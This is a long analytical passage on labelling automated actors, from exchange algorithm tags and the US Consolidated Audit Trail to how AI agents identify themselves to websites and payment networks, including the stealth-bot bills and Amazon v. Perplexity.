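The limit of ten orders a second is a good compromise for hobbyists, who do not need to file anything about their software. But it still allows 36,000 orders an hour, and it does not restrict the size of any one order. A speed limit makes more sense for an exchange, where the concern is programs flooding the market, than it would for office software, since the agent in the supplier payment lost $48,000 with only two actions.

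The rules for registered algorithms are much stricter. The exchange must approve each one a broker offers, and the broker must seek approval again before changing it. SEBI calls an algorithm a "black box" if users cannot see or reproduce its logic. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever its logic changes. A trading agent built on a large language model would almost certainly be a black box, and its provider might have to register it again whenever the underlying model was updated.

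Exchanges can use these labels to shut down one faulty program while the broker's other customers keep trading. SEBI requires them to have a "kill switch" that stops all orders from a particular algorithm ID. The switch would work poorly against a small user, because blocking a standard tag would also block everyone else who shared it. The exchange would have to ask the broker to cut off the individual client.

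### What supervisors have done with the tags

A few months after tagging began in Germany, Karsten Hiestermann, who supervised the Frankfurt exchange for the state of Hesse, said that regulators had underestimated the difficulties and that "the quality of surveillance suffered". Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* reports that between 90% and 95% of orders already carried a tag. The surveillance unit had the data but had to buy new technology to analyse it. Hiestermann still thought the tags were useful because they enabled his staff to ask questions.

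Coombs's interviews from 2014 and 2015 give a better idea of those questions. Before the rule, surveillance staff could see which trader had sent an order, but one trader might be running six strategies at once. This made it hard to recognise "layering", in which a trader who wants to sell places a series of buy orders to make demand look strong, sells when the price rises, and then cancels the buy orders. A firm that runs two unrelated programs, one buying and one selling, can produce much the same pattern of orders by accident. With tags, an investigator can see that algorithm 4 placed the buy orders and algorithm 5 made the sales, and can ask the firm how the two are connected.

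With the tags, the investigator knows which programs to ask about and can check whether algorithm 4 cancels its orders every time algorithm 5 finishes selling. The tags do not show whether the firm meant to manipulate the price. A careful manipulator could split the scheme between two programs so that it looked like a coincidence.

The evidence that this works is weak. Coombs had no figures on how many cases the tags had helped to bring and could not interview the front-line staff who used them every day. Some of those who praised the rule had helped to create it. Coombs acknowledges these limits but argues that inconsistent tags can still help, since an investigator compares one algorithm's orders with another's and does not need an accurate count of either. That seems right for firms that tag with some care, but such comparisons would not help with the firm that used four tags if those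 covered everything it did.

Tagging also changed how firms worked internally, which may be the more useful lesson for companies that run AI agents. When German regulators asked for documents explaining how trading algorithms worked, only some of the largest high-speed firms, about 20% of the market by the regulators' estimate, could supply them. Some banks were using programs from outside suppliers that nobody on the trading desk understood. Compliance officers told Coombs that traders used to brush them off, and that the rule gave them the authority to demand explanations. At one firm, compliance officers began to sit in the trading room and make traders justify any program change the traders considered immaterial.

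Labels can also show how far automation has spread, as Chan and colleagues hoped agent IDs would do for AI. Haynes and Roberts, economists at the US futures regulator, sorted CME trades into automated and manual using characteristics in the exchange's data, presumably including Tag 1028. From the two years ending in October 2016 to the next two years, the automated share rose from 54.1% to 67.6% in metals, from 57.5% to 66.5% in energy, and from 45.8% to 59.5% in livestock. Haynes and Roberts also found that automated traders held positions for much less time than manual traders, often under a minute.

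Figures like these depend on traders labelling their orders correctly. If some firms marked automated orders as manual and later corrected the mistake, the reported automated share would rise without any change in how people traded. Such corrections probably would not explain a 13-point rise in metals, but they could easily account for a small change.

### Wrong tags and late ones

CME's platform rejects any message in which Tag 1028 holds a value other than 0 or 1, so whoever submits an order must declare it manual or automated. Someone who hides a program therefore has to make a false statement and can't just omit the label. In the supplier payment, a record without a label looked the same as a record of Palmer's own work. An accounts system could avoid this problem by requiring every entry to carry either "person" or "agent".

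The platform cannot verify the digit, so CME relies on audits. It requires firms to keep a record of every message for at least five years, with times accurate to the millisecond that the person entering the order cannot alter, and auditors can compare this record with the labels. Some false labels would be easy to catch, such as 200 "manual" orders from one operator in a second, but a program that worked at a person's pace would leave no such clue.

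A wrong tag can lead to disciplinary action. Customers who connect directly to CME need a clearing member to guarantee their trades, and that firm is also responsible for the accuracy of their operator IDs and manual or automated marks. It must act if it knows or should know that a customer's labels are wrong. The job of checking therefore falls to a company that knows the customer and can cut off their access. In the EU, investment firms must regularly compare their reports with their own trading records and promptly tell the regulator about any errors they find.

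Compliance has still been uneven. The smaller trading firms that Coombs interviewed complied with the German rule only nominally or not at all. They said they lacked the money and technical staff, and some doubted that the surveillance teams could use the data they already had.

India delayed its rules by up to eight months because brokers could not finish their software before they knew exactly what it had to do. SEBI meant the rules to apply from 1 August 2025, but the exchanges issued their detailed instructions only on 22 July, and SEBI moved the date to 1 October. The exchanges then revised the instructions in the second half of September. SEBI (2025) reported on 30 September that most brokers needed more time, and gave those who were not ready until 1 April 2026. It also set interim deadlines for registering products and joining a test session, and barred brokers who missed them from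 taking on new API customers starting 5 January 2026.

### Why an exchange can insist on a label

An exchange has unusual power over the people it asks for labels. Its members need its permission to trade and have agreed to a rulebook that lets it punish them. Customers who are not members have to trade through a member firm. All orders arrive through the exchange's systems in a fixed format, so adding a field is fairly simple, and the exchange can refuse any order that leaves the field empty. A trader who dislikes the rule cannot easily buy the same contract elsewhere.

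The exchange can also use a label to decide how to handle an order. CME requires traders to state the country they are trading from. For its new event swaps, the platform checks that field and immediately rejects orders from places where the product is not allowed. CME could treat automated orders differently in the same way, for instance by capping their size.

These advantages shrink when several gateways are involved, as regulators found when they tried to combine records from all US stock exchanges and brokers in the Consolidated Audit Trail. They mostly disappear on the open internet. In the supplier payment case, the fraudulent email came from a stranger, the account number was changed in the manufacturer's own software, and the money left through a bank. No single body's rules covered all three. The bank comes closest to an exchange, since it has a contract with the manufacturer and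 can refuse a payment. Card networks have also begun to ask shopping agents to identify themselves. An ordinary website has no such control over its visitors. Even if it required every visitor to declare "person" or "agent", most agents could answer "person".

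## What a complete record costs: the US Consolidated Audit Trail

The tags on one exchange let a regulator follow a trader only on that exchange. The United States has more than two dozen stock and options exchanges, and a trader can spread a scheme across several of them. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single database meant to track every order on all of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, and they finished in 2024. It has cost several times the forecast, and the SEC is now cutting it back. Anyone who wants a central record of AI agents' actions can learn from the CAT, because its costs and the opposition to it are well documented.

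### Following an order between firms

For decades, SEC investigators sent brokers questionnaires printed on blue paper. An electronic version from the late 1980s, called "electronic blue sheets", remains in use. It covers only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). It therefore omits cancelled orders, which are the main evidence in layering investigations. Other systems did record orders, but each covered only part of the market, and combining their data was slow and prone to error.

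The Flash Crash of May 2010 made the problem urgent. Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the crash the impetus for the CAT. The SEC proposed the database 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule two years later by three votes to two, as reported in SIFMA's *SEC Approves New Rule Requiring Consolidated Audit Trail*. (SIFMA is a trade association for securities firms.)

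Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker sends 300 to one exchange and passes the other 200 to a second broker, who sends them to another exchange. Each firm reports to a central database what it did with the order, including any change, cancellation or trade, under its own order number. When an order passes between firms, both report the handover, so the database can link their reports and give the whole order a single ID. A separate customer code, the same at every broker, lets regulators see everything one customer traded.

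The two records of the supplier payment have no similar link. The manufacturer's accounts system and its bank each recorded the $48,000, but an investigator would have to match the entries by hand unless both contained the same reference number.

The firms' clocks also have to be synchronized, or a trade might appear to happen before the order that caused it. A new SEC proposal would require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders and for allocating shares after a trade could be off by up to a second.

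### The cost of a million events

When the SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, it expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted over $248 million for 2025. Savings during the year reduced that to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

The number of events grew even faster than the budget. The plan assumed 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Options account for much of the growth, because dealers' computers constantly revise the prices they offer. The SEC calculated that the median number of daily options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

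| | 2016 forecast | First 2025 budget | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of the database | $55.8 million | $248 million | $156 million |
| Events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion | 154 trillion |
| Cost per million events | $3.82 | $1.61 | $1.01 |

The last two columns use the 2024 event count, so the true cost per million events is lower if trading has grown since then. Even under the first 2025 budget, the cost per event was less than half the forecast. At the forecast rate, 154 trillion events would have cost about $588 million.

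SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". That fairly describes the total, but based on the calculation, higher volume seems to explain the whole overrun. This doesn't show that the system was managed well, because computing also became cheaper over those years.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* blames the CAT's cost on the way the exchanges ran it. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, set the CAT's budget, which took effect unless the SEC objected, whereas Congress has to approve the SEC's own spending. Brokers paid much of the cost but had no vote. The volume figures do not rebut this criticism, because someone still had to decide whether every options quote was worth keeping.

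Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* reports that the operators estimated they would save $23.5 million to $32 million by keeping data for less time, and another $14 million to $19 million by no longer reprocessing late reports.

A rule that made companies report every action by an AI agent would carry the same risk, because its cost would depend on how many steps agents took, and that number could easily grow tenfold in a few years. Limiting the rule to significant actions, such as payments and changes to bank details, would make the cost much easier to predict.

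### What the reporting firms pay

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *PwC Offers 10 Key Points on SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Plan* (2016) gives an estimate of $1.7 billion a year for the industry's cost of reporting to the CAT, about 30 times the forecast cost of running the database. At the volume expected then, the reporting cost was about $116 per million events. Presumably most of it was for converting each firm's records into the common format and correcting errors.

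The industry also expected to keep spending $1.6 billion a year on existing reporting systems, and the SEC set no date for shutting them down. FINRA retired one in September 2021, but the blue sheets are still in use.

These are forecasts, and actual spending may be quite different. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking firms how much reporting cost them.

Brokers and exchanges also fought over who should pay for the database. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a funding model that let exchanges pass all their costs to brokers. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the court found the model inconsistent with earlier rules and based on outdated cost projections. The exchanges then ran the CAT on money they had already collected. In March 2026, the SEC approved a replacement that splits the CAT's cost for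 each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The new model does not allow brokers to be billed after March 2028. Opponents have challenged it in the same court.

### Privacy and the removal of names

The original plan was to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. Critics feared that the government would monitor people it did not suspect of wrongdoing, and that a single data breach would expose everyone's information. The American Securities Association, a trade group, told the SEC that collecting personal information violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024 accused the agency of "dystopian surveillance".

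The SEC gave way on personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. On 13 January 2026 it made those exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held.

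The SEC replies to critics that regulators may use the CAT only for regulatory work, and that its rules require encryption, access controls and logs of who uses it. But it also asked the public how to stop "a bad actor at the Commission" from monitoring someone out of personal or political hostility. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data had added to the pressure to remove investors' identities.

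Regulators still need names when they find something suspicious. They can use the CAT's customer code to find the person's accounts, then ask the brokers who owns them. They also rely on the blue sheets, which may be less secure. An industry group told the SEC that one blue-sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, linked to particular trades. The privacy reforms will therefore be incomplete until regulators have a safer way to request names. FINRA is considering how to build one.

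### A fraud found in the data

The CAT has helped investigators catch at least one large fraud. Lawrence Billimek, a trader at the investment firm Nuveen, tipped off a retiree, Alan Williams, about thousands of the firm's trades. Williams traded ahead of the firm, then closed his positions after the price moved. The scheme brought in more than $47 million, and SEC staff uncovered Williams's trading by analysing CAT data. Both men pleaded guilty. ThinkAdvisor's *Retiree Gets Jail for $47M Insider Trading Scheme* (2025) reports that Billimek received nearly six years in prison and that Williams was jailed in April 2025. It describes the case as one of the first criminal prosecutions based on CAT data.

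The evidence was largely that one customer repeatedly traded just before a large investor did. Investigators could find that pattern with customer codes alone and ask for the names afterwards, so the case does not show that the database needed personal details.

The blue sheets could also have supplied the completed trades, but investigators would first have needed some idea of whose trades to request. With the CAT, they can search the whole market for a pattern before they have a suspect. This ability is probably the CAT's greatest benefit, but the civil-liberties critics object to it because the search covers millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

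### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete data older than five years. On 27 March 2026, it shortened the period to three years, relaxed processing deadlines and approved a cap on spending. The SEC (2026) estimated that the March changes would save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The changes will also make long-running schemes harder to investigate, because regulators looking into trades more than three years old will have to ask brokers for blue sheets, which do not include cancelled orders.

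In April, the SEC opened a review and asked whether it should replace the CAT altogether. Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further. In August, Atkins announced that the SEC would move to rescind the 2012 rule (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

The SEC published that proposal on 20 November. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same trading data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would pay for the database. Randall reports that the plan aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. A cut of that size from the 2026 budget would bring the CAT's cost to roughly what the SEC expected in 2016. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

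SIFMA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel had all supported having Congress fund the CAT, according to Legis1. Much of the industry's opposition therefore seems to have been about who paid for the CAT and who controlled it. The American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal, although it would have the government hold the records directly. Names had already been removed from the records, which may have made that easier to accept.

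### Labelling a log and pooling everyone's logs

For a company that runs AI agents, labeling the records it already keeps would be much cheaper than sending them to a central database. The agents at the firm described earlier produce two million log entries a day, each about one kilobyte long. Adding "AP-07, copy 3f91" to every entry would take 16 bytes each, or 32 megabytes a day, which is less than 2% more storage. Setting up each agent's own credentials can still take days.

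If the firm had to report those entries to a central database, the database might cost only about $2 a day at the CAT's 2026 rate. Preparing the reports would cost $232 a day, or about $85,000 a year, at the rate implied by the 2016 industry estimate. These figures are only a rough guide. Stock orders all have similar fields, while an invoice, a code change and a tax form share few, so converting agents' records could well cost more. A small firm would also spread the cost of the software over fewer entries.

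Privacy is another reason not to pool agents' records. With the investor's name removed, an order for 100 shares looks like thousands of others. But an agent's grocery order still contains a delivery address, and its request for a medical appointment may describe an illness. Replacing names with codes would therefore protect people much less than it does in the CAT, unless the database also left out most of what the agent did.

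Companies could instead keep their own labelled records and release them only to authorised investigators. Brokers generally have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request, but a labelling law could set a shorter deadline, perhaps 24 hours, when the agent may still be running.

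## How agents identify themselves to websites, APIs and payment networks

An investigator who wants a company's records of its agents must first learn which company to ask. A website or bank can usually tell only if the agent identified itself when it connected. Agents have traditionally done this with a line of text that any program can fake. A newer method, in which the agent's operator signs each request, is much harder to fake, but it is optional. Some operators have a commercial reason not to use it, because a store that recognises a rival company's agent can block it.

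### The user-agent string

When a browser requests a page from a website, it sends a few lines of text called headers. One of them, the user-agent string, names the software making the request. Chrome on a Windows computer and an honest shopping agent might send these two strings:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36
  (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/148.0.0.0 Safari/537.36

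ShopHelper/2.1 (operated by Example Shopping Ltd)
```

The website cannot check either one. Whoever writes the program chooses the string, so a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) can send the string used by Chrome or by a search engine the site wants to let in. Some programs send misleading strings without intending to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may run inside Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome, and need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

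Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* calls this an honour system, since nothing forces a program to obey the file. The file refers to programs by name, so a rule against ShopHelper won't stop a copy of ShopHelper that identifies itself as Chrome.

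Sites can also check a request's IP address, the number that shows which network it came from, against the addresses some operators publish for their agents. An address is harder to fake than a line of text. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and are only loosely tied to the customer renting them. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation. API keys work well between business partners, but an agent that might visit any site cannot arrange a key with every site in advance.

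### Why an agent in a browser looks like its user

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which a civil liberties group and four other organisations filed in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, sets out which computer does what. If a customer asks the Assistant to reorder printer ink from Amazon, it works roughly like this:

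1. The browser, on the customer's own computer, requests the product page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser makes the click and sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Only the browser contacts Amazon. Its requests come from the customer's home internet connection and contain the customer's cookie, a unique code that Amazon gave the browser when the customer logged in. This information is all genuine, and it identifies the customer, just as the accounts system's record identified J. Palmer.

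Websites can more easily spot an agent that runs in a browser on its operator's servers, because its requests come from the operator's network. They therefore struggle most to recognise agents that run on people's own computers.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a site check which operator's agent is visiting. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, and Sandor Major of Google first wrote it as an individual draft, like those by Sharif and Hood. An IETF working group has since taken it up and intends it to become a standard, but the September 2026 version is still a work in progress.

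Suppose ShopHelper's operator adopts it and a customer asks the agent to find black printer ink:

1. The operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent prepares a request for the store's ink page. It adds the address of the operator's key page, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
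3. The agent puts the store's name and these details into a short text, and signs that text with the private key.
4. The store receives the request and fetches the public key from the operator's key page. It can keep a copy for later visits.
5. The store rebuilds the same short text from the request it received and checks it against the signature. If someone has changed the store's name or the expiry time, the check fails.
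6. The store decides what to do with a request from this operator. It might let the agent in, limit how many pages it can load, or turn it away.

In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
GET /ink/black-xl
Host:             the store
Signature-Agent:  ShopHelper's key page
Signature-Input:  covers the Host and Signature-Agent lines;
                  created 14:05:00; expires 14:06:00;
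                  key ba3e64; tag web-bot-auth
Signature:        k8Tq...
```

A thief who copies ShopHelper's user-agent string can no longer pass as ShopHelper without the signature in the last line, which the thief cannot produce. If a visitor sends no signature, the store can refuse the request and ask for one.

The signature in this example ties the request to one store, but not to the ink page or to anything the agent orders there. Someone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the same store until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend only that it expire within 24 hours. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the page address and a hash of the request's contents. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only read a page and contain nothing to protect. But if an order's quantity is in the unsigned part, someone with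 access to the request could change one cartridge to forty and the signature would still be valid. A store should therefore require a signature that covers the page address and the contents before it accepts an order.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key from ShopHelper's key page signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also doesn't authenticate human users, so the store still doesn't know which user wanted the ink.

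An operator that a site has blocked can abandon its key page and set up another. The protocol does not prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A signature is useful mainly because it lets a site connect an operator to its past behaviour. A sensible store would treat an unfamiliar signature much like no signature, then give the operator more freedom as it built up a good record.

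The label identifies an operator's key page, which thousands of copies of the agent may share. The draft allows but does not require each copy to add its own number in an extra header and sign that too. Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an operator can state its identity, purpose and its agents' expected request rate.

To let Comet's Assistant sign its requests, Perplexity could put one private key in every copy of the browser, but a skilled user could extract the key and sign anything as Perplexity. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers and send the signature to the browser, but it would then learn more about the sites each customer visited. Giving each browser its own key would avoid that problem, though stores might be able to track customers by their keys unless the keys changed often.

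### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined the documentation of 30 leading agents. It found 21 with no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check, while six used strings or addresses that made them look like ordinary browsers. It found only one agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. These are counts of products, not visits, and developers may have adopted signatures since.

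*Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to Increase Transparency* (Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, 2026) puts automated programs at more than half of all web traffic. CNHI reports that, according to New York news organisations, the share is similar at some news sites. Both figures include search engines and simple scripts as well as AI agents, and neither shows how many of the programs hid what they were. An agent that passes as a person is counted as one, so any measure of unlabelled agents is likely to be too low.

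### Paying through an agent

When an agent is only browsing, a store may be satisfied with knowing which operator runs it. Before the store takes a payment, it also wants evidence that the customer agreed to it. Visa, Mastercard and Google each published a scheme for providing this evidence in 2025.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a store, and the signature covers the page address and a single-use number, so a thief cannot reuse the signature. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. With Agent Pay, Mastercard registers the agent and issues it a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the customer has set. The customer's bank can then see that an agent made the purchase.

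Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the customer's consent, which it records in signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, the store signs the contents and price of the basket, and the customer signs to approve that exact basket. If the customer will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance, such as "black ink for this printer, no more than $40, by Friday". A separate payment mandate shows the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

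Such a mandate might have prevented the loss in the supplier payment if the bank had supported mandates and L. Brandt had signed one listing the supplier's real account number. The bank would have found a different number in the agent's instruction and could have held the payment. A mandate only to "pay approved invoices" would not have stopped it.

Signatures provide evidence in a dispute, but card-network rules and consumer law still largely determine who pays. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. A customer who gave an agent permission to use the card may find it hard to argue that a purchase was unauthorised, even if the agent bought the wrong thing. The table shows the likely outcomes for the ink order under existing rules.

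| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used a stolen card number | No mandate from the customer | The store or the customer's bank, as in other card fraud |
| The agent spent $360 | A purchase above the $40 limit | Disputed: perhaps the store or bank that ignored the limit, or the agent's provider |
| The agent paid $36 for ink that didn't fit the printer | A price within the limit, but the wrong product | Disputed: the customer, unless the store takes the ink back or the provider pays |
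| The store sent a different product from the one in the basket | A signed basket that does not match the delivery | The store |

Lawyers are most likely to be needed for the second and third rows. A computer can check a limit of $40, but it can't always check whether the ink fits or a hotel is "good". A signature on the customer's instructions is more useful when those instructions are clear.

These schemes also depend on agents choosing to use them. An agent in the customer's browser can still type an ordinary card number into the checkout page, and the purchase will look to the bank as if the customer made it.

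### The stealth-bot bills

Publishers have asked legislators to make disclosure compulsory. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026, and Representative Laurel Lee introduced the federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, on 23 July with Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis. The table draws on the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and an analysis of the New York act in *Web Scraping Digest* (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026).

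| | New York act | H.R. 9915 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website, digital platform or online service |
| Required label | Software and version, the company behind it, and all uses of the content | Identity and purpose, including any proposed use of the content |
| Banned conduct | Using an unlabelled crawler in a way that burdens a news source or causes it economic harm | Using an unlabelled bot in a way likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation; deliberately disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI |
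| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The FTC and the states |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |

Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the New York act by 13 October, according to Martinez and colleagues. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted in June that she would probably wait until after the November election. The federal bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both it and the Stop Rogue AI Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

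Both measures name AI agents in their definitions. The federal definition of a "bot" includes any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, which taken literally covers Chrome. But both measures ban only specific conduct, and an unlabelled agent that reads one page and does no harm would violate neither measure. Lee's office therefore overstates the federal bill when it says the bill "requires automated web crawlers to accurately identify themselves".

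The ban on disguising a bot as a person is the part of H.R. 9915 most likely to apply to agents like the Assistant, because a violation doesn't require harm to the site. The ban would also seem to apply on government websites. If an agent filed a tax form through a citizen's browser, its operator might break the law by making the agent look like the citizen, but only if the operator intended to misrepresent or conceal the agent. Courts would have to decide whether leaving the browser's normal user-agent string in place is enough to show that intent. The case would be stronger against an operator that had refused a site's request to identify its agent.

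Neither measure makes clear how to count violations. If an unlabelled bot copies 1,000 articles in a day, H.R. 9915 might allow a penalty of up to $53,000 for the whole visit, or up to $53 million if each article counts separately. Martinez and colleagues raise the same problem with the New York act, under which a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $450,000. The FTC could not settle the question by regulation, because the federal bill does not authorise it to write regulations.

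The required label also has practical problems. Martinez and colleagues doubt that all the information New York wants would fit in a user-agent string. A file like the one in the IETF draft could hold a longer statement of purpose, but an agent's operator may not know the purpose. A customer who asks an agent to summarize a news article might want the summary for a school essay, a share purchase or a competing newsletter. The operator could honestly write "answering a user's question", but a publisher would learn little from that. Both measures refer to the user-agent string, so an agent with a Web Bot Auth signature would probably still have to send an accurate string.

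Bot traffic is a real problem for publishers. An executive at Axel Springer, which owns Politico, told AdExchanger that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs now go on managing bots. Conan Gallaty, chief executive of the *Tampa Bay Times*, said that bot traffic had made it harder to serve customers. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, wrote the federal bill, whose supporters include *The New York Times* and Reddit.

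Labels might not solve that problem. The Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, said that many of the bots come from Russia and China, where American regulators will have trouble collecting fines. A publisher must also detect a disguised bot before anyone can penalise its operator. New York's approach is to let publishers obtain subpoenas that make internet providers identify suspected violators, without first filing a lawsuit. This could expose an operator hiding behind a home internet connection, but also a private person whose browser looked suspicious. Martinez and colleagues find no apparent limit on what the publisher may then do with the name.

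### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why an operator might refuse to label its agent. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's Assistant its own user-agent string. SCC Online (2026) calls this decision the core of the dispute and reports that Amazon said such a string would let it block the Assistant.

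Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer intrusion, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges held that the customer accesses them, using the Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions.

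In August, the Ninth Circuit sent Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity back to the district court. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

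The appeals court did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It expressly limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Amazon can still set rules for its customers in its terms of service, but enforcing them means acting against those customers. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who may now be the ones Amazon can sue.

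Under the court's reasoning, a log that lists only the customer is legally accurate about who accessed the store, even though it omits the software that chose what to click. Intrusion law therefore would not require the agent's name to be recorded, so a labelling law would have to require it as well as the customer's.

The ruling may also encourage companies to build agents that are hard to recognise. Ropes & Gray (2026) advise developers that they are less likely to face claims under the intrusion law if their agents connect to other companies' systems through the user's device. An agent that contacts a store from its operator's servers is easier to identify, but its operator has less protection under this ruling. If H.R. 9915 became law, its ban on disguising bots would discourage companies from making agents hard to recognise.

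### The case for anonymous access

Amazon had a commercial interest in recognising the Assistant, because an agent that compares prices across sites could send customers elsewhere. Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, does not do this, according to EFF's brief. The brief, which supported Perplexity, cites research estimating that restrictions on comparing air fares cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. That estimate is for a different market, but the incentive to restrict comparison is much the same.

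Goldman accepts that sites need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than they need. A rule that only required labels would let sites exclude rivals without having to justify it. Combining the label with a right of access, as the AI AGENT Act would for large platforms, would address much of this concern.

Journalists and researchers also need anonymity, because a website that recognised their programs could block them or show them different results. EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) describes how The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. Its programs identified themselves as Firefox browsers so that reporters could see what an ordinary shopper would see. ProPublica used a program that imitated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers away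 from cheaper products.

Tests for discrimination work similarly. EFF's brief cites a study in which researchers used automated browsers to send booking requests to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white ones. Hosts who knew the requests came from a research program would probably have answered differently, or not at all. Security researchers also need to visit malicious sites without warning the people who run them.

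These projects usually load far fewer pages than a company that is copying a whole news archive, and the bills partly account for this by requiring harm in most cases. But "commercial operation" and "economic harm" are broad terms, and an investigation that embarrasses a company may well reduce its sales. The federal ban on disguise would probably not apply to The Markup's programs if they used no generative AI, but a reporter who gave the same job to an AI agent might break the law. The New York act covers only visits to news sources, so it would not affect research on Amazon, but Martinez and colleagues note that it has no express exemption for non-profit groups. In August, EFF joined 18 other organisations in urging Hochul to reject the act (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*).

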